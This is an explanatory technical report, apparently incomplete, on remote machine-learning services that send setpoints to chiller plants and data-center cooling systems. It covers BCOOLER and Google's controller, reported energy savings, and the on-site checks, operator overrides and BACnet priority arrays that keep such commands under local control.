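# Cloud-hosted control of AI-managed facilities and local fallback

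## Setpoints, local controllers and the remote service

Data centers, campuses and large commercial buildings depend on cooling machinry that requires decisions every few minutes about how cold the water should be, which machines should run and how hard. At most sites, an on-site computer makes these decisions using fixed rules. At some, a machine-learning system outside the site, called the remote service, makes them. It reads the site's sensors over a network connection and computes a set of target values, called setpoints, such as a water temperature of 7 °C. It then sends the setpoints to controllers on site, which try to hold them.

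Remote services have cut energy use even at plants where engineers had recently tuned the control rules. They also make a plant rely on a network link, a model and a vendor, any of which can fail while the servers or the people inside still need cooling. What happens then depends mostly on the fallback, the control the plant switches to when the remote service is unavailable or the site rejects its commands.

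### A chiller plant

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from chiller plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the common layout, which has two separate water loops. In the chilled-water loop, pumps send cold water to coils in the building, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air, and then back to the chiller, a large refrigeration machine. The chiller moves that heat into the condenser-water loop, which carries it to outdoor cooling towers, where evaporation releases it to the atmosphere. In cold weather, some plants can stop the chillers' compressors and cool the water passively. Bigger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, both to add capacity and to keep the plant running if one breaks down.

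The settings affect one another. For example, colder condenser water uses more electricity at the towers but less at the chillers. At one plant that Luo and colleagues studied, running one chiller drew less power than running two when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), but two drew less than one at 800 tons. The best combination changes with the weather and the load, so choosing it better can save energy without new machinery.

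### Layers of control

Interlocks are the protections closest to the equipment, and they stop or block a machine regardless of what any controller commands. A chiller typically shuts down if water stops flowing through it, because the still water could freeze and burst the tubes. In refineries and chemical plants, where a fault can kill people, engineers often build the safety system separately from the ordinary controls, so that a failure of those controls does not disable it. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes this practice. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or operate physical equipment.

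Above the interlocks come the local controllers. Each one reads a sensor, compares the reading with a setpoint and moves a valve, pump or fan to close the gap, over and over. The usual rule for how far to move is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int e(t)\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between setpoint and measurement, and $u$ is the signal to the valve or motor. The three constants set how strongly the controller responds to the present gap, the accumulated gap and the gap's rate of change. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) write in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, that PID remains the most common controller in industry because it is cheap, simple and robust. A PID loop keeps using its last setpoint until it receives a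 new one, so it will hold 7 °C for a month if nobody sends another number.

Supervisory control supplies the setpoints and decides which machines run. In an ordinary plant, the sequence of operations does this with fixed rules programmed on site. For example, a rule may start a second chiller above some load or lower a water temperature when the weather turns humid. The rules usually run in the building management system (BMS), which links the local controllers and gives operators a screen to run them from. Engineers write the rules from experience and basic physics. Luo and colleagues point out that rules close to the optimum in all conditions are very hard to write, because the possible combinations of setpoints are so many and depend on so much outside the plant. Equipment also ages and sensors drift, so a sequence that suited the plant when it was new may suit it less well later.

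In the usual design, the remote service takes over this supervisory job but not the control below it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways a learning system can connect to a building's controls. It can tune the constants of an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work with a controller that plans ahead using an explicit model of the plant, or generate setpoints and schedules for the controllers below it. Remote services mostly do the last. The local loop then works the same way whether its setpoint came from a rule, an operator or a remote computer.

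The division of labor also suits the speeds involved. An inner loop has to settle before the outer loop moves its target again, or each will keep correcting for the other's changes. *IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) describes a control platform, used in more than 30 indoor farms, whose inner loops respond 3 to 10 times as fast as the loop that sets their targets. A supervisory layer can therefore tolerate a few minutes between commands and a few seconds of network delay, though a valve controller often cannot.

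### The remote service in the Purdue model

Industrial engineers use the Purdue model to sort a site's devices into levels, and security guidance relies heavily on it. The levels below follow the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. The right-hand column applies the levels to a chiller plant. Real sites differ, especially in where the sequence of operations runs.

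| Level | General contents | In a chiller plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Temperature and flow sensors, valves, pumps, fans |
| 1 | Local controllers | The chiller's own controller, the PID loops |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator screens, the sequence of operations |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The archive of past readings, maintenance systems |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers, company-wide systems |

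The remote service performs a Level 2 or 3 function, but it runs outside the site, beyond Level 5, so its commands have to cross every boundary on the way down. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighboring levels, so that a Level 4 device cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2 or below. It also suggests a buffer network, called a demilitarized zone, between the office and plant networks. A setpoint from the internet should therefore stop at an intermediate machine before it reaches a chiller.

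Cloud-hosted control departs from older practice. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Releases Cloud SCADA Security Guidance* notes that operators traditionally kept supervisory systems off the internet and even off the company's office network. (SCADA stands for supervisory control and data acquisition, the usual name for such systems at dispersed sites.) CISA still prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and no outside system has standing access to the plant. A service that only advises staff fits that preference easily. Remote setpoints fit it less well because commands still have to come in, even if a device on site opens the connection and fetches them. A gateway that lets data travel only outward would rule out remote setpoints.

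### Google's change from recommendations to direct control

The best-known case is Google's data centers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that produced recommendations. Google trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. Two other groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could avoid recommendations that would break an operating limit. In a live test at one data center, cooling energy fell by 40% while the recommendations were in use.

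Staff had to vet each recommendation and carry it out by hand. They told the developers that this took too much effort and asked whether the same savings were possible without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the direct control that Google had adopted by 2018. Every five minutes, a cloud service took a snapshot of the cooling system, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent its choice to the data center, where the local control system checked it before acting. That check was one of eight safeguards. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its on-site rules.

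The savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months, measured as electricity per ton of cooling against the site's past performance. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credit the data for the improvement. That is plausible, but the correlation does not rule out other changes to the system as a cause. The drop from 40% in 2016 to 30% in 2018 does not mean that direct control did worse, because the two figures were measured differently and Google had deliberately kept the automatic system within narrower limits. The 2016 figure came from switching recommendations on and off in a test, while the 2018 figure was a trailing twelve-month average.

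These figures are historical and come from a company reporting on its own plants, so they are not a reliable guide to what a new customer would save today. Later trials in commercial buildings with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls, saved 9% and 13%. The aims have also shifted somewhat, and steadier temperatures matter at least as much as the electricity bill in data center work by Phaidra, a vendor of AI control for industrial cooling. Phaidra reports that its agents cut temperature overshoots during sudden jumps in computing load by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control, and says it is extending them through the liquid-cooled data centers of the cloud company CoreWeave.

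### Why the model sits offsite

Operators and vendors have several reasons to host the model off site. Training the model and searching through candidate actions take more computing power than a typical building controller has. A central service can also pool data from many sites. Vakhnovskyi describes a cloud tier that uses controller settings and seasonal strategies learned at established farms to get new ones started faster. The vendor can update one system instead of visiting every plant, and one team of specialists can monitor all the plants.

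The reasons for cloud hosting are not equally strong. A month of five-minute readings from the plants Luo and colleagues studied gave about 10,000 training examples, a tiny dataset for machine learning, so a single plant hardly needs the cloud for computing power alone. Pooling data across sites also has limits. Evans and Gao warned that a model tuned for one data center may not suit another, and Vakhnovskyi, who relies heavily on pooled data, still runs all real-time control on site because a network outage must not interrupt a farm's climate control. Central updates and the shortage of specialists seem to be stronger reasons, though both have as much to do with the vendor's business as with the plant.

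### Advice, remote setpoints and offsite logic

Three quite different arrangements go by the name of cloud control, and a lost connection means something different in each.

In an advice-only arrangement, the service recommends actions and people carry them out. Google's 2016 system worked this way. So does one of the lower autonomy levels in Vakhnovskyi's platform, where a grower might see a suggestion to lower the night temperature by 1.5 °C, with a confidence of 76%, and can accept, dismiss or schedule it. If the link fails, the staff lose the service's advice, but the facility keeps running as before.

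With remote setpoints, the service writes target values into a local control system that can run the plant without it. Google's 2018 system worked this way. In the Trane trials, engineers modified the BMS so that it could switch between its normal rules and the outside commands. The BMS also ran an admission check, an on-site test that accepts, alters or refuses each command before it reaches equipment. Phaidra likewise keeps the existing sequence of operations in place to limit what its AI may set. The plant has a fallback from the first day because the old rules are still there. The commands themselves are the greater danger. CISA warns that when AI acts directly on a plant, problems can escalate before operators notice, and it advises limiting such control where no person is in the loop.

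Under offsite logic, the control rules run in the cloud. The equipment on site passes readings out and commands in, and may have no program for deciding when to start a second chiller. There is no fallback unless somebody builds one. Interlocks will still protect the machines, but if they shut the machines down, cooling stops. According to Industrial Cyber's *UK’s NCSC guides migrating SCADA systems to cloud for OT organizations*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says operators who move supervisory systems to the cloud need to work out how critical functions would recover from an outage of the cloud or of the connection, and to consider emergency "break-glass" measures for regaining local control.

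From here on, this report mainly covers remote services that send setpoints to a complete local control system. In a sales conversation, this arrangement is easy to confuse with one where the control logic runs offsite. CISA tells buyers to ask whether a vendor's product can run on the premises or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

### An example plant

How much any of this matters depends on how fast a plant warms up. Take one with 100 cubic metres of chilled water and a steady heat load of 1 MW, about 285 tons. If the water mixes well, its temperature $T$ follows from a heat balance:

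$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{\text{heat in} - \text{heat removed}}{\text{density} \times \text{specific heat} \times \text{volume}}$$

Water has a density of about 1,000 kg per cubic metre and a specific heat of about 4,186 joules per kilogram per kelvin. With a total loss of cooling, the heat removed is zero, and

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 4{,}186 \times 100} \approx 0.0024\ \text{K per second} \approx 0.14\ \text{K per minute}$$

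The water gains one degree in about seven minutes and 0.7 degrees in the five minutes between commands from a service like Google's. After a partial loss of cooling, it warms proportionally more slowly. If the chillers still remove 0.8 MW, the water warms by about 0.03 degrees a minute, and an operator might not notice for a while.

The formula is optimistic in assuming that the pumps still run. If they stop, the cold water stays in the tank and the rooms heat up much sooner. The formula also leaves out whether the coils can absorb enough heat as the water warms. *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (Guo and Barooah, 2025) calculates the most heat the coils can absorb as the flow times the specific heat times the difference between the highest allowable return temperature and the supply temperature. Suppose the example plant supplies 48 kg of water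 a second at 7 °C and the return temperature can be no higher than 15 °C. Once the supply reaches 10 °C, the coils can absorb just 1 MW, and above that temperature they fall short. The supply reaches 10 °C about 21 minutes after the cooling stops, and from then on part of the heat stays in the rooms.

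## How the remote service computes its setpoints

The best documented remote service is BCOOLER, which DeepMind, Google and Trane ran on two live chiller plants. Luo and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its later actions to increase the reward. BCOOLER's reward is the negative of the plant's energy use, so it is highest when the plant uses the least energy.

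Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads the plant's sensors, generates up to about 100,000 combinations of setpoints, predicts the effect of each, rejects those likely to break a limit and sends one of the rest to the site. The calculation has to finish within a minute so that the command isn't based on outdated readings.

### From sensor readings to candidates

A cycle starts with 50 inputs, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. The plant had 176 measurements available, but the developers had too little training data to use them all well. The output is 12 settings, listed here with their ranges for one of the two sites.

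| Setting | How many | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chilled-water temperature, one per chiller | 3 | 40–52°F |
| Chillers running with compressors | 1 | 0–3 |
| Chillers running in passive ("free") cooling | 1 | 0–3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 1 | 42–52°F |
| Cooling towers running | 1 | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 1 | 40–100°F |
| Condenser-water flow | 1 | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
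| Condenser-water and chilled-water pumps running | 2 | 1–3 each |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 1 | 12.5–20 psi |

BCOOLER's developers wrote fixed rules to choose the number of chillers and left the other settings to the search. A chiller could start or stop at most once every two hours, so before turning one off, the system would have to predict whether the others could carry the load for that long. The neural networks predict only 15 minutes ahead.

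Even with only four values for each of the seven continuous settings, the table allows $4^7 \times 432$, or about seven million, combinations. BCOOLER builds its candidates one setting at a time and drops any partial combination that breaks a limit, which usually leaves around 100,000. It samples values more densely near the current setting, so most candidates are small adjustments and a few are large ones. If too many remain, it keeps a random selection of about 100,000.

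### Choosing a candidate

Ten neural networks score every candidate. Each takes the 50 readings and the 12 settings and makes 25 predictions: the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and 24 highest or lowest values that particular measurements will reach in that time. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be close together for situations that are common in the data and further apart for rare ones. BCOOLER uses the average of the ten networks' predictions, $\mu$, as its prediction and their standard deviation, $\sigma$, as its uncertainty.

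It then applies two rules. For a measurement $c$ with an upper limit $u$, it keeps candidate $a$ only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

From the candidates that pass, it picks the one with the smallest value of

$$\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$$

where $E$ is energy use. The constant $\alpha$ sets how heavily uncertainty counts against a candidate, and it was 1 in the trials. The penalty on energy has a purpose beyond general caution. The lowest of 100,000 predictions is quite likely to be one that the networks got wrong in the flattering direction, and candidates of that sort often have a large $\sigma$.

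Take three invented candidates and a limit of 45°F (7.2°C) on the temperature of the water leaving the plant.

| Candidate | Predicted temperature | With uncertainty added | Predicted power | With uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.5°F | 44.7°F | 410 ± 5 kW | 415 kW |
| B | 44.6 ± 0.6°F | 45.2°F | 395 kW | not needed |
| C | 43.9 ± 0.3°F | 44.2°F | 405 ± 20 kW | 425 kW |

BCOOLER discards B, although B has the lowest predicted power and a predicted temperature under the limit. It then chooses A over C. C would probably use slightly less power, but the networks' predictions of its power differ by 20 kW.

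In 5% of cycles BCOOLER explores, which means it treats uncertainty about energy as an attraction. A day has 288 cycles, so this happens about 14 times. The exploration rule ranks candidates by $\mu_E - \alpha\,\sigma_E$, which gives 405 for A and 385 for C, and so it favors C. It does not always pick C, because it makes a weighted random draw:

$$P(a) \propto e^{-\beta\,(\mu_E(a) - \alpha\,\sigma_E(a))}$$

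With power in kilowatts and $\beta = 0.01$, the service would choose C about 55% of the time and A about 45%. It would not choose B, because the temperature rule excludes B before exploration starts.

### Limits on actions and limits on measurements

The engineers gave BCOOLER 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future measurements. An action limit applies to a number that BCOOLER chooses. For example, one chiller's setpoint may not exceed 42°F. BCOOLER can check every candidate against that limit before sending a command, so it can guarantee that the command complies. It can't guarantee that the chiller will reach the setpoint or that someone entered the right limit.

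A measurement limit applies to a later sensor reading, for example that the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. The reading depends on the command, the weather, the people in the building and the condition of the machines. Some limits also change. One water temperature limit depended on several other readings and on values that the facility manager could change.

Adding $\sigma$ to the prediction makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures their spread correctly, candidate A would still go over 45°F about one time in 18. The real risk could be higher, because ten networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong.

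In one live trial, BCOOLER met the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the site's existing rule-based sequence of operations. Some limits were so tight that the sequence of operations also violated them, and the developers worked with Trane to correct those limits. Conflicting limits could also leave BCOOLER with no candidate, in which case control returned to the sequence of operations.

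### Learning from the plant's records

The developers retrained the networks every day to include the latest records. Early versions predicted energy use well, but their predictions hardly depended on the setpoints.

The cause was the historical data. The old rules had kept many settings the same, so the records contained little about what a different setting would do, and a network could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load. Such a model is useless for control because it gives nearly the same score to every candidate. The ordinary measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem, so the developers wrote tests that changed one setting and held everything else fixed. One test moved the chillers' setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers and past data would suggest.

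Cutting the number of inputs helped, but it was not enough for some settings, such as the number of condenser-water pumps. The developers ended up training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, giving up about ten times as much data from the old rules. Exploration is also useful because it gives the next day's model more varied records to learn from. For a little over an hour a day, the plant runs on settings chosen partly to gather information.

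### Whether Google's controller was reinforcement learning

BCOOLER grew out of the controller that Google already used in its data centers, and writers disagree about whether that earlier system used reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* described it at launch as reinforcement learning that works by trial and error. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still calls it reinforcement learning, but the magazine is not very reliable on the details. It reports a 15% improvement in overall power usage effectiveness, whereas Google (2016) reported a 15% cut in the overhead, which is only the part of that ratio above 1.

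Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". Their description of the controller fits equally well with model predictive control, an older method that repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the plant. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but will not count Google's controller unless a public primary source establishes that it qualifies.

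The best evidence in favor comes from Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, who call BCOOLER's core algorithm "similar to" the one in the data centers. The two may differ in exploration, though. Gamble and Gao report that their controller dropped low-confidence actions, and they do not mention deliberately trying uncertain ones. An operator has more reason to ask whether a controller explores than what its method is called, because a controller that explores will sometimes run the plant on settings whose effects are poorly understood.

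### The two BCOOLER trials

One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings. The other was a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and the site's own rules controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site, because weather and load change a plant's energy use too much for a comparison of one month with the next to show much.

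Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each changeover, when the plant could still show the effects of the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours into bands of similar outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each band. Then they averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands where the plant spent more time.

Rawat assigns the 9% energy saving to the university and the 13% saving to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the two sites. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On a hot day most of the machines must run near full capacity whatever the controller does, so a site with a long hot season might save less. At one site the savings also grew during the trial. More training data may be the reason, but Luo and colleagues also suggest software fixes and the autumn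 weather.

The baseline in the trials was a sequence of operations that engineers had already retuned while preparing the sites for AI control. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant, which is probably right. But the plant's owner could get part of that larger saving from the retuning alone, without the remote service.

Even the retuned rules were fairly crude in places. Some of BCOOLER's advantage came from its condenser-water setpoints. In the conditions that Luo and colleagues compared, the old rules used a single setpoint, while BCOOLER used lower ones on average, and the plant's total power fell. A better rule might have achieved some of this saving.

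*When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) simulated a learned controller that chose the condenser-water setpoint and the number of chillers to run. The controller learned roughly the rule that engineers already use. It kept the water about 4 K above the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest that evaporation can reach, and started the second chiller at a load of about 720 kW. It beat a tuned version of that rule by only 1.3%. The simulated plant was small and had far fewer settings to coordinate than BCOOLER's, so 1.3% is not a forecast for a real site. The result does suggest that a percentage saving depends heavily on how good the old rules were.

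### Field results from 2025 and 2026

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed recent trial, with more than 2,000 hours of learned control in a commercial data center in China during 2024. The system controlled the fan speeds and water valves of up to 11 air-cooling units in each of two server rooms. It replaced the local PID controllers, whereas a supervisory service sends setpoints to them. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under PID control, and the paper reports no violations of the temperature limits.

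The main technical advance is that the system learned entirely from past operating records, without experimenting on the live plant. BCOOLER's developers had found records generated under the old rules close to useless. Zhan and colleagues made better use of theirs by building physical knowledge into the model, such as which sensors sit near which cooling unit. If this works elsewhere, operators who will not accept experiments on a live site could still use learned control.

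The percentages are less impressive than they look, though. They cover the cooling units but not the chillers that supply them. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, and Zhan and colleagues note that wider valves can slightly raise energy use on the water side. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing runs in October and November with PID runs in early May, when server loads were similar but the season was different. In one room, the cooling units' power fell from about 37 kW to 30 kW, while the servers drew around 600 kW.

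Commercial data centers also use learned control, though most of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. FLUIX AI (2026) reports that its software directly controlled the cooling at the TenHats data center in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months, within limits set by the operators. It claims a 6.6% improvement in power usage effectiveness and no breaches of the conditions promised to customers. The energy saving of 0.4 MWh a day, about 17 kW on average, is modeled. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports that adaptive AI controls save 900 MWh a year, or roughly 100 kW on average, at a Frankfurt site. Equinix, which operates data centers for many customers, has the controls at several facilities and is considering a wider rollout.

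*Emerging Paradigms in the Energy Sector* (2025) estimates that better setpoints would typically save 3% to 8% of energy cost in an office building that was already well run. That range is below both BCOOLER results, which is consistent with the idea that good existing rules leave less room for savings.

Control of sudden heat may have improved more than energy savings have. According to GeekWire, Phaidra has worked with CoreWeave and the data center operator Applied Digital on a method that predicts heat spikes when computing work surges. Phaidra's *News & announcements* describes this as feed-forward control, running on production Nvidia systems. A feed-forward controller responds to the computing load before a temperature sensor registers the heat it produces. BCOOLER's five-minute cycle suited cooling demand that changed over hours, but a computing load can jump and fall back within one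 such cycle.

These savings remain hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported double-digit figures may be a poor guide to what operators would save at their own sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticized the best-known figure, Google's 40%, in 2018 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

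A trial can also overstate savings by measuring only part of a building's energy use. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) reviews 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. Only 34 of the trials controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 papers explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from neighboring rooms. In the paper's simulated example, an advanced controller heats a quarter of a building and appears to cut the cost there by 18%. The neighboring rooms lose heat through the shared walls and cost more to heat, so the whole building saves only about 1.5%. BCOOLER avoided this error because it controlled entire chiller plants, but its figures leave out the fans inside the buildings, which may use more energy when the chilled water is warmer.

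Published savings rarely include the cost of getting the system to work. *Building2Building* (2026) cites a review of more than a hundred field deployments that found inconsistent savings and little reporting of integration costs. BCOOLER needed a lot of engineering at each site. Its developers spent a lot of time working with Trane and the facility managers to turn the managers' knowledge of the plant into exact limits, and Luo and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm would work without significant changes. The work may continue after installation, since *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that learned controllers in the field have performed worse as conditions changed.

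## How the site checks a command before acting on it

BCOOLER tests candidate commands against dozens of limits before it sends one to the site. The command is still worth testing again at the site because the service's copy of the limits may be out of date, the plant may have changed since the service read its sensors, or someone other than the service may have sent the command.

Suppose a remote service sends a plant with two chillers a command to raise its chilled-water setpoint from 7°C to 8°C and stop the second chiller. Sites run different tests in different orders, but a thorough site would check this command roughly as follows.

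### From arrival to equipment

The site first confirms who sent the command and that nobody altered it on the way, usually with digital signatures or certificates. This blocks commands from outsiders but doesn't show that a command is sensible, because a faulty model's commands also have valid signatures. The site can also restrict which settings an authenticated sender may change. BCOOLER changed only 12 settings, so it didn't need access to every device in the buildings.

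The site next checks the command's age, because an attacker can record a signed command and resend it a week later, and a legitimate command can sit in a queue until it no longer suits the plant. A timestamp and a serial number guard against both. BCOOLER's networks predict only 15 minutes ahead, so no prediction would support a command older than that. A new command could also be based partly on old readings, because BCOOLER filled small gaps in its data with earlier values, as Luo and colleagues explain. The site can detect this only if the command includes the time of the readings as well as the time it was sent.

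The range check compares each value with the minimum and maximum the site allows. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a simple range check used in a trial in occupied housing. A fixed rule barred thermostat setpoints below 17°C regardless of the learned controller's output, and the thermostat's built-in software had its own limits. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a safety envelope built into the structure of a learning controller for chilled-water valves.

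A site can refuse a value outside the range or replace it with the nearest allowed one, which engineers call clamping:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \max(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_{\text{des}}))$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the value the service requests and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the value the plant uses. With an upper limit of 9°C, a request for 12°C becomes 9°C. Clamping lets the site keep using the service, but it can change one setting without adjusting others that depend on it. If the service chose colder water so that it could slow the pumps, and the site clamps only the temperature, the coils get slower water that is also warmer than planned. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a method for data center cooling that instead moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, measured across all the settings together. This method respects limits that link several settings, but a numerically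 small change can still have a large effect on the plant. With either method, the site should report back the value it used, because otherwise the service will learn from commands that the plant never carried out.

A value within the allowed range can still be too far from the current setting. If the site allows a change of 0.5°C per command, moving from 7°C to 8°C takes two commands. BCOOLER limited the size of its own steps, and the housing trial's developers suggest penalizing fast changes during training to prevent rapid cycling and make the equipment last longer. A limit enforced on site rules out sudden changes, which a training penalty only makes rarer.

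Large machines need a timer that limits how often they start and stop, such as the two-hour rule for BCOOLER's chillers. The timer should watch the machine as well as the commands, because a machine can start and stop too often without any remote command causing it. *Automated Cloud-Based Continuously Optimizing Energy Management System* (Kamel, Piette and colleagues, 2024) describes a 120-ton chiller at Pomona College in California that started and stopped far too often because it was too big for the building. The problem lasted from the chiller's installation in fiscal year 2016 until staff fixed it in March 2020. The building's standard 15-minute records didn't show the problem, but one-minute data did.

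The repair more than doubled the chiller's energy use, from 103 kWh the day before to 242 kWh the day after. Kamel and colleagues still considered it worthwhile, because rapid cycling wears a chiller out and this one cooled the college's data center. A model trained only to save energy would tend to undo that repair unless a limit stopped it.

The site then checks the command as a whole. A chiller needs a condenser-water pump, for example, so a command that starts a chiller and stops the last pump is contradictory even if each setting is within its limits. Some contradictions are harmless. BCOOLER always sent settings for both compressor cooling and free cooling, and the plant ignored the ones that didn't apply. But a site that accepts only part of a command may end up with a combination of settings that nobody has tested, so accepting or refusing the whole command is usually safer.

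The interlocks are the last check, and no command can override them. But if an interlock shuts down a chiller, the building loses cooling, so the earlier checks need to catch most problems.

### Google's eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for the automatic system Google was using in 2018, but they give a clear location for only some.

| Safeguard | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Estimating uncertainty and dropping low-confidence actions | Offsite |
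| Checking each action against safety limits twice | Offsite, then again on site |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | Both ends |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | On site |
| Human override of any AI action | With the data center's operators |
| Continuous monitoring for broken limits | Not stated |
| Automatic failover to a "neutral state" if AI control breaks a limit | Not stated |
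| Smooth transfer during a failover | Not stated |

The last three would have to run at least partly on site to be useful when the link is down. Gamble and Gao also don't explain what the neutral state is.

The double check is more useful if the two sets of limits come from different sources. Google's operators defined the limits that the cloud service used, and the local control system had its own set. If one person had entered the same wrong number in both, the second check would not have caught the mistake.

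The automatic failover acts after the AI has broken a limit. That is probably soon enough for a comfort limit in an office, but it may be too late for a limit that protects servers, because the backup needs time to cool the water again.

### The BACnet priority array

A command that passes every check may still conflict with one already in force. For example, an operator may have manually set the water temperature that the new command would change. Many buildings settle such conflicts with BACnet, a standard protocol that lets controllers from different manufacturers communicate.

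Each setting that several parties may command has a priority array, a list of 16 slots ranked from level 1 (highest priority) to level 16 (lowest). *Command prioritization*, from the industrial controller maker Beckhoff, gives the rules. The setting takes its value from the highest-priority slot that has an entry. A sender releases control by writing an empty value, NULL, into its slot. If all 16 slots are empty, the setting takes a stored default, Relinquish_Default. A command sent without a priority goes into slot 16.

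The standard fixes the meaning of only a few levels. The table shows one way to fit a remote service among them, but the site chooses which levels to use for the service and the local rules.

| Level | Standard meaning | Example in a cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety | A firefighter's switch stops a fan |
| 2 | Automatic life safety | The fire alarm system stops a fan |
| 5 | Critical equipment control | Defrosting |
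| 6 | Minimum on/off time | A timer keeps a chiller running |
| 8 | Manual operator | An operator's override from the BMS screen |
| 10 | Available | The remote service |
| 16 | Available, and the default | The sequence of operations |

The operator's commands must override the service's, and the service's must override the local rules. The example below shows how a chilled-water setpoint would then change over a day, with a stored default of 7.5°C.

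| Event | Level 8 | Level 10 | Level 16 | Setpoint in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules run the plant | empty | empty | 7.0°C | 7.0°C |
| The service writes 8.0°C | empty | 8.0°C | 7.0°C | 8.0°C |
| An operator writes 6.5°C | 6.5°C | 8.0°C | 7.0°C | 6.5°C |
| The service writes 8.5°C | 6.5°C | 8.5°C | 7.0°C | 6.5°C |
| The operator releases | empty | 8.5°C | 7.0°C | 8.5°C |
| The service releases | empty | empty | 7.0°C | 7.0°C |
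| The local rules release | empty | empty | empty | 7.5°C |

When the operator releases the override, the setpoint jumps two degrees to a value that the service wrote, perhaps hours earlier. An entry has no expiry time, so it can also stay in force after the link to the service fails. If an operator forgets to release an override at level 8, the service stays locked out of that setting indefinitely.

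The minimum on/off timer has priority over an operator's command, so it can keep a chiller running after an operator tells it to stop. Only commands at levels 1 to 5 can override the timer. Suppliers also assign the open levels differently. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) assigns level 7 to a delay for heavy equipment, while Beckhoff by default uses level 7 for manual control at the machine and level 8 for manual control from a distance. An engineer connecting a remote service to a building with equipment from both suppliers would need to check how each device uses the levels.

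The array determines which command takes effect, but it doesn't check whether the value is sensible or whether the sender chose the right priority level. The software in the Pomona project let its users choose the priority of each remote command. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes a system that limits the levels a user can command according to that user's privileges, and a remote service's account needs a similar limit. In the arrangement above, if a service leaves out the priority, its commands go into slot 16 and overwrite the local rules' entry. When the service releases the slot, the plant gets the stored default until the local rules write again.

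Each setting also has its own array, so an operator who overrides the water temperature leaves the service still controlling the pumps. The service may then keep choosing pump speeds to suit a temperature the plant is no longer using. Some settings have no array. In Siemens' system, a new command for one of these settings replaces the old value, so there is no earlier value to return to.

A service that writes straight into the array bypasses the admission check unless the receiving controller runs one. At Pomona, before turning on remote control, engineers added about two lines of code to each controller so that it could accept outside commands and return to its own program. The small size mattered because many of the older controllers had only kilobytes of memory. A fuller set of checks may not fit on devices like these, in which case the site would have to run the checks on a gateway or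 in the BMS and make sure that no command can reach the controllers by another route.

### The enable switch in the Trane trials

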